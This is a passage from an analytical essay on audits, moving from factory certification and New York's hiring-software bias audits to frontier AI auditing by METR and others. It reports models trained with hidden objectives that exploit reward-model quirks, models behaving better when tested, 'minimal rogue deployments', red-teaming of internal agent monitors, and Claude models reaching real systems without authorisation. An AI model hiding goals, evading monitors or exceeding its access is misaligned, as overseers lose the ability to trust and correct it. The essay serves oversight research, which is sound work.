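SA8000 is a labour standard for factories. Its owner, Social Accountability International (SAI), leaves the auditing to separate certification firms. According to SAI's *Q & A* (2012), the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi on 20 August 2012. The factory burned 22 days later, on 11 September. That December, SAI put the deaths at nearly 300, but later accounts give lower figures, such as "up to 260" in The News International's *Baldia factory fire victims movement for safety of workers goes on*.

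The certificate meant the factory had met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. Two inspectors had visited to examine working conditions. Yet when the fire broke out, the building had barred windows and only one open exit, according to the press account in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Some workers jumped from the upper floors, and many others died from smoke and heat.

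Later investigations traced the casualties to the factory's missing safety protections. The labour-rights group Clean Clothes Campaign lists functioning emergency exits among them in its *Statement on the twelfth anniversary of the Ali Enterprises fire*, and argues that working alarms and escape routes would have let the whole workforce get out. The group's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* cites a computer simulation of how the building's irregularities kept workers from fleeing in time. A Karachi court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, but this does not excuse certifying the factory, because a factory needs usable exits however a fire begins.

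Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes SA8000 as a certificate granted after an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. A factory could pass such an audit with a genuine evacuation policy, floor plan with exits marked and file of training records, and still keep its doors locked during the shift. The defence given by the Karachi factory's main customer, the German clothing retailer KiK, also points towards checklist compliance. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK wrote that an independent firm had audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011, and that it had placed its orders in good faith because fire protection "has been installed".

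An empty list of findings proves only that the factory dealt with each fault the auditors wrote down, and an installed exit is useless if someone has locked it. But checklist compliance may not be the whole explanation. If managers unlocked the doors for the inspectors' visit, that was gaming, and if they invented training records, that was fraud. An auditor could have guarded against both checklist compliance and gaming by arriving unannounced in the middle of a shift and trying every door.

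The certificate itself may also have done harm. An article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* argues that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve safety once the factory held it. The argument is plausible, since a buyer who believes a factory is safe has little reason to pay for new fire exits, but it comes from campaigners, and nobody can know what the owners would have done without a certificate. In 2018 victims' families took a complaint about RINA to the Rome office of the OECD, an organisation that publishes rules of conduct for multinational companies.

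### New York's audits of hiring software

The fullest AI case so far is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which regulates "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers who use one have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool.

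The audit centres on a number called the impact ratio. The auditor works out the selection rate for each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool passes 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, meaning a woman who applies is 60% as likely to pass as a man. For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

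American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no such limit. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. The audit is in effect an evaluation, because it measures the tool without a pass mark. Compliance depends only on whether the employer obtained the ratio, published it and sent the notices, so an employer that posts 0.6 complies as fully as one that posts 1.0.

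The number can also be misleading. The city's rules let employers share an audit that pools their data, and pooling can hide bias in both directions. The table gives an invented example with two employers that use the same tool.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.6 |
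| Pooled | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.0 |

Every figure in the pooled audit is correct, and both employers could publish the perfect score. Small samples also make the impact ratio unstable. If ten women apply and three get through, one more success raises their rate from 30% to 40% and the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino ran into similar difficulties when they built software to run the required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists data reliability, the range of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the areas that need attention. Their firm, Eticas.ai, sells auditing tools, so it has an interest in broader audits, but it also has direct experience with the legal minimum.

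*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Suppose the tool recommends men and women equally, but recruiters ignore most of its recommendations of women. Either audit would satisfy the law, but only an audit of the whole process would find the bias.

### Who decides whether the law applies

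In New York City, an employer needs an audit only if its hiring software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets the city's test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means.

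The second condition is easy to avoid. An employer that gives the software 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a written test 25% must commission an audit. If it instead gives the software and the interview 38% each and the test 24%, the software no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer can conclude that the law does not apply. Most applicants would get the same result as before. The employer makes this assessment itself and does not have to file it with anyone.

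For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't establish that any employer broke the law, bad as they look. If all 391 employers used covered tools, about 95% of them failed to post a required audit; if only the 18 that posted audits did, none failed. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but an outsider can't work out where without knowing how much weight each employer gives its software. A website without an audit may therefore mean a violation or an exemption, and Wright and colleagues named the paper after this problem.

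The discretion also affects which audits get published. An employer with a low ratio has a reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool, since publishing a ratio of 0.6 could attract a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. The published results may therefore make hiring software as a whole look fairer than it is. Safety frameworks for frontier models can have the same problem when the developer decides which models are new or capable enough to need the full set of tests. A developer could classify its riskiest release as a minor update and avoid those tests while still following its framework.

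The notices were supposed to help applicants protect themselves. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the group's work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

### When the city's own checks went through the motions

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 problems.

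Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The violations were only potential because the Comptroller did not decide them as legal cases, and one company may account for several. Even if half turned out not to be violations, the department would have missed most of the rest. The sample also included only companies that had published something, so it left out firms that had wrongly decided the law did not cover them.

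The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding on potential violations. The procedure existed on paper but staff worked without it, which is a clear example of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, this time within the regulator.

Complaints were an unreliable alternative. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls never reached the department and applicants may not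 know that software rejected them.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train its staff, track the annual audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which should reveal more than documents alone. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had already identified. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, expect more structured enforcement if the department keeps its promises.

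The prospects have improved since then. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. If the department demanded these inventories, along with the weight each employer gives its software, it could begin to answer the question the students couldn't.

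### The allegations against Delve

Software can now produce much of an audit's paperwork, which makes checklist compliance cheaper. The start-up Delve sells AI tools that help companies with SOC 2 reports and with US health-privacy and European data-protection rules. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous Substack writer accused the company of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the claims and says the reports look similar because they use standard industry templates. Some customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to competitors.

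These allegations are unproven and come from an anonymous source. Fabricating evidence would be fraud, which falls outside the definition of checklist compliance. Delve's explanation is more relevant because templates are a normal part of the business. If honest reports on different companies can look nearly identical, a customer who reads one has little chance of telling whether the supplier thought hard about its security or just filled in the blanks.

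### What checklists do well

The best evidence for checklists comes from surgery, where skilled people sometimes forget simple steps. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals around the world introduced it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements may explain part of the change.

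A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications after 101 hospitals adopted such checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The province required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklists. Ontario's hospitals started from a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. But we would also expect the contrast if a checklist helps when a team uses it to talk through an operation, and does much less when staff tick the boxes because the hospital has to report a number.

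Checklists also make omissions visible. The public knows how weak New York's bias audits are because the law made employers post them. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems in documents that no employer had to produce before 2023. A vague duty to "use hiring software fairly" would have given the students nothing to count. Meeting a minimum on paper is also better than not meeting it. A developer with no written rule for withdrawing a dangerous model is unlikely to withdraw one smoothly in an emergency.

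For AI companies, checklists seem best suited to known dangers with known remedies, where the likely failure is that someone skips a step. The table applies this idea to four risks. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Risk | Item on the checklist | How well it suits a checklist |
|---|---|---|
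| A former employee steals the model weights | Staff lose access on the day they leave | Well: the auditor can compare leaving dates with access logs |
| The company releases a version that it never tested | The safety tests ran on the exact version released | Well: the auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the files |
| Users get round the safeguards | The filter blocks a list of known tricks | Partly: attackers will invent new tricks |
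| The model conceals a dangerous ability | The company ran a test for hidden abilities | Poorly: the test may not detect them |

The last item is the most likely to mislead. It looks as definite as the other three, and an auditor could tick it just as quickly, but a "yes" would show only that the company tried. A standard could reduce this risk by requiring the auditor to report how well the test detects abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. If the test found only four out of ten, readers would know to give a tick little weight.

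The wording of an item also matters. "The company has a procedure for revoking access" can be true for years while former employees' passwords still work. "The auditor chose 20 people who left this year and found that none could still log in" is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, and checking it takes perhaps a day. The same approach would help with the committee that never read its report. Instead of asking for the minutes, the auditor could ask three members separately what the most worrying result in the report was and what they decided to do about it.

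## Access: what the auditor is allowed to see

The third premise of the case for audits is that the auditor sees enough to tell a safe company from one that only looks safe. An auditor could ask three committee members in an afternoon what worried them in a test report, but the company could refuse the interviews, send a lawyer to sit in, or offer the minutes instead. AI companies have given outsiders much more access since 2024, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's evaluators were working inside the company. But the public still sees little of the evidence these outsiders see.

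### Four kinds of access

With query access, or black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and the calculations it performs while producing an answer. A company can also let the auditor read its records or interview its staff.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
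| Questions only | Send prompts and read the answers | Dangerous answers that the auditor manages to trigger | Behaviour that only rare prompts trigger |
| Internals | Study the model's calculations, or retrain a copy | Knowledge and abilities that the model does not normally show | How the company uses the model, and what other models it has |
| Records | Read training data, test results and incident reports | Where a behaviour came from, and which tests the company left out of its public report | Anything that nobody wrote down or handed over |
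| Staff | Interview the people who did the work | What the records mean and which ones matter | What staff don't know or won't say |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. If the public sends the same model ten million prompts a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers daily. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt make the dangerous answer more likely, and use them to guide the search. That auditor can also retrain a copy of the model so that it stops refusing requests. If the copy then explains how to make a nerve agent, the original already contained that information but refused to give it.

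The auditor also needs access to the whole product, including the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that an AI agent consists of a model and this software, known as a harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports her saying that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An auditor who tests only the model may therefore underestimate what the product can do.

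Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. The claim about documents is an exaggeration, since New York's Comptroller found 17 potential problems largely by rereading bias audits that employers had published. But those were short documents about a simple ratio. An auditor searching an AI company's archive could spend months on the wrong files when an engineer could point to the right one in a minute.

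Interviews help only if the auditor understands the answers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. A nonprofit would struggle to meet this requirement when auditing a company with thousands of staff.

### Does deeper access find more?

In early 2024, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on querying them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that access to a model's internals allows stronger attacks and a better understanding of why it fails, and that training records and internal test results help auditors decide where to look. Companies worried that auditors might leak the weights, so the paper proposed ways for auditors to work without taking a copy, such as restricted remote access or a secure room at the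 company. The argument was strong, but it was based on what various techniques could do rather than on a trial comparing auditors with different levels of access.

Anthropic ran such a trial a year later. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train models using a reward model, a second AI system that scores the answers. The researchers first gave their model documents describing invented quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, regardless of what the user wanted.

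Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all succeeded. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed.

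This supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the quirks the model exploited. With a real hidden objective, the data might contain no such documents. The researchers later found that the model would reveal its objective if they had it write the user's side of a conversation. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, though many ordinary chat products don't allow it.

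A larger follow-up, *AuditBench* (2026), found more mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it would not admit to when asked. An AI agent then audited them with different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own were of little help when the agent had to decide how to use them.

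The results are consistent, because an auditor with access to a model's internals can still ask questions. But AuditBench suggests that the benefit of this access depends on how good the tools are, and current tools for reading a model's internals are weak enough that clever questioning can beat them. For now, access to the training records and staff may be more useful to an auditor than access to the weights.

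### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All of this assumes that the auditor knows what there is to examine. That assumption failed badly for nuclear inspectors in Iraq. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Inspectors counted the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

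The inspectors' count was correct. The agency also had the right to ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice it kept to the sites on Iraq's list. The secret programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights. Satellite images and defectors also helped them decide where to look.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt on top of their existing inspections. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and research related to nuclear fuel even if no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

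The agency also words its conclusions according to its access. Where it has only the older rights, it reports that a country's *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It can say this about *all* of a country's nuclear material only if the Protocol is in force and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. An AI auditor could easily do the same by stating whether a conclusion covers all of a company's models or only those on the company's list.

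### Models that never leave the company

For an AI company, the closest thing to an undeclared site is a model that it uses internally and never releases. Tests before release do not cover such a model. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. For example, a model used only inside the company could still speed up AI research or sabotage it.

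In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses Model 2, an unreleased system in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests it may have been held back because it is specialised for internal work, or because it is too capable or dangerous to release, among other possible reasons.

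In this case Anthropic told the public that the model existed. To find out whether there are others, an auditor needs a way to check that the company's list of models is complete, beyond asking the company. Computing records could help, since training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. If a company's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in a quarter, and the declared training runs, experiments and customer services account for 85 million, the auditor can ask what the other 15 million were used for.

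This resembles the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and it has similar limits. It could expose a large secret training run, but a company can modify an existing model with a tiny fraction of the computing power, which would fall within the margin of error. Chiodo's advice applies here too. Engineers usually know which model they used last week, so an auditor who interviews ten of them separately has a fair chance of hearing about a model that is missing from the list.

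### From document reviews to desks at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 ranged from reading a report to spending eleven weeks inside the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, for which it had the report and some additional non-public material. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. An auditor with poor access can sometimes make up for it with such outside evidence, as long as the model is available to test.

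In September, METR (2026) summarised a preliminary check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic itself. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues took place under terms that predated the company's promise of deeper access. The table compares these two with METR's study of AI research, published in November.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
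|---|---|---|
| Check of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of queries with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Study of AI research, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

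METR also worked inside several companies at once. Its *November 2025 progress report* described a plan to assess each developer as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", small unauthorised operations in pursuit of the models' own goals, such as getting more computing power.

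METR placed a red-teamer, David Rein, inside Anthropic for that project, and he found several weaknesses that models could exploit there. METR also lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by questioning a released model, because customers have no access to the monitoring systems.

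On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. His essay called on every frontier AI company to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This was the first step in a plan to slow AI development, since companies would be more willing to slow down if they could tell that their rivals were doing the same. Amodei committed Anthropic to the step immediately, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported the idea.

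An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). The company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Its stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

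EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. It also reports that METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance and decides what information falls within them. Amodei's essay had named security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information as grounds for redaction, and had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

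Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Bank examiners have legal powers to demand records, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators and their access. Chiodo doubts that people who share an office with a company's staff can stay impartial.

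### What METR learned in eleven weeks

In its assessment of 5 November, its largest published work from inside Anthropic, METR examined how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI. It was an evaluation rather than an audit because it had no pass mark, but METR used the same access to check Anthropic's risk report against the company's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

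Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa says the access still exceeded METR's expectations. He adds that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and staff for information about them.

The main finding was that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models had probably doubled. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

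The four kinds of access help explain how METR got this far. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-off jump, and an outsider who saw only public releases would not have had those scores. Internal records showed when each model became available to most employees, so METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline. Interviews supplied explanations that benchmarks could not. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

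METR also compared the private version of the risk report with the public version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Even a careful reader of the published report could not have discovered this. It is probably the best example so far of what an outsider with deep access can add.

Better access did not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, so METR could not settle the question by asking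 them.

The November assessment went much deeper than the Frontier Risk Report, but into a narrower question at a single company. Readers can't use it to judge whether OpenAI or Google is accelerating faster. A company that gives auditors this kind of access also attracts bad headlines that its more secretive rivals avoid, which is a reason to want the same access at every company.

### Who gets to see the evidence

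Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

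One reason to redact is security. A detailed account of the weaknesses in a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it, perhaps including a future AI model trained on the text. Evaluators can be targets too. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

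In November, however, Anthropic's stated reason was competition. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its rivals. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, also said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Withholding them has a real safety justification, because anyone who fears that AI research is moving too fast should not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But a company that cared only about profit would redact the same passages and could give the same reason, so outsiders can't infer much about Anthropic's motives from the reason it gave.

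Critics reply that readers are left to trust the auditor's judgement. METR largely concedes this, noting that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. With evidence this ambiguous, another team might have settled on 1.4 instead of two, and outsiders have no way to find out. Readers would lose little by not seeing clear-cut evidence, because any competent auditor would draw the same conclusion from it.

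Some critics expected problems with redaction from the start. Chiodo told Krywko in September that Anthropic had "already lost the game in terms of safety" by reserving the right to redact in its first proposal. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's verdict seems too harsh, because the redactions did not hide all of the bad news. The conclusions that remained were uncomfortable for Anthropic, which had told the public that the speed-up was below two, and METR could say that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold. Edwards has the better case, since Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive and benefits from that decision. The October terms limit redaction to set categories, while the November assessment allowed it for any non-public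 information. But if "proprietary" is one of the categories, the stricter terms might permit most of the same redactions.

An auditor can also review the redactions. METR (2026) had the unredacted original when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and it judged the redactions against four criteria, beginning with their scope. Readers then know at least that someone outside the company has compared the two versions. This check works less well when the redacted document is the auditor's own, because the auditor is then describing cuts to its own evidence.

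Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

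Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said this did not rule out showing them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety.

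Byrne has the stronger argument. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so showing it the document would help competitors only if someone leaked it. That risk is real and grows with every reader, and most MPs would struggle to interpret training data anyway. A second technical team bound to secrecy could read the evidence for them and report only whether it agreed with METR. The UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, would be an obvious candidate.

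## How much a clean result proves, and for how long

Even an auditor with full access has to generalise from thousands of tests to the billions of questions a model will answer, and the company keeps changing the model after the audit ends. The fourth premise of the case for audits is that a clean result still supports a strong, lasting conclusion. How strong that conclusion is depends mostly on how likely the audit was to catch a problem if there was one, and nobody has good figures for that in frontier AI.

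### The accountants' formula

Accountants plan their work with the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- AR (audit risk) is the chance that the accounts contain a significant error and the auditor gives a clean result anyway.
- IR (inherent risk) is the chance that such an error arises in the first place, before anyone checks.
- CR (control risk) is the chance that the company's own checks miss it.
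- DR (detection risk) is the chance that the auditor also misses it, given that the company did.

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. It cautiously assumes that an error has arisen (IR = 1) and judges that the company's own checks catch half of all errors (CR = 0.5). Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 10%, so the auditor must test enough to catch at least 90% of the errors the company misses. If it assumed the company's checks caught nothing (CR = 1), it would have to catch at least 95%.

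An AI auditor mostly can't base these estimates on experience with many similar companies, as an accountant can, because nobody knows what share of dangerous abilities a developer's tests miss.

The formula is also easy to misuse when the auditor repeats the company's work. Suppose a developer's test for hacking ability misses half of all dangerous models because its prompts are poor. An auditor who reruns the test with the same prompts will miss the same models. Detection risk is then 100%, and audit risk stays at 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 50% unless the auditor uses different tests.

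### What 3,000 clean tests show

Let p be the fraction of uses in which a model fails, for instance by giving real help with a weapon, and let n be the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them come back clean is

(1 − p)^n

Setting the probability of a clean run of n tests equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p gives the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

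| Clean tests (n) | Upper bound on failure rate (3/n) | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests without a single failure, the system could still fail a million times in a billion uses. It might not fail at all, but the tests can't show that.

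Even these bounds are too optimistic for most AI testing, because they assume that the tests are independent. Testers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller set of questions. If 3,000 prompts are 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the model treats all the wordings alike, the auditor has run only 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10%.

The bounds also assume that the tests resemble a random sample of real use, but real users write in languages the testers don't speak and keep conversations going for hours. Attackers are an even bigger problem because they look for prompts that fail. Once someone posts a working trick online, a failure that occurred once in a million prompts becomes almost certain for anyone who copies it. If the people or programs grading the answers miss half of the failures, the bound doubles. Some models may also behave better when they detect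 a test.

Anthropic ran into the problem of representativeness when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have gone online. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, so a more careful reading of the 141,000 would not have found it. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR.

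Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4). The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been easier to find than an incident of another kind.

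Failure rates are also the wrong measure when the question is whether a model can do something at all. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. The model still made mistakes, but METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without more and harder tasks. METR judged from the available evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, which is a reasonable expert opinion but was not established by the tests alone.

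### What a pass does to the odds

A customer or regulator wants to know how likely a system is to be unsafe now that it has passed. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(unsafe | pass) = u(1 − c) ÷ [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)s]

Here u is the chance, before the audit, that the system is unsafe, c is the share of unsafe systems the audit catches, and s is the share of safe systems that pass. Suppose 20% of systems are unsafe and 95% of safe ones pass. The table shows how two audits would perform on 1,000 such systems.

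| | Audit catches 70% | Audit catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that pass | 60 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
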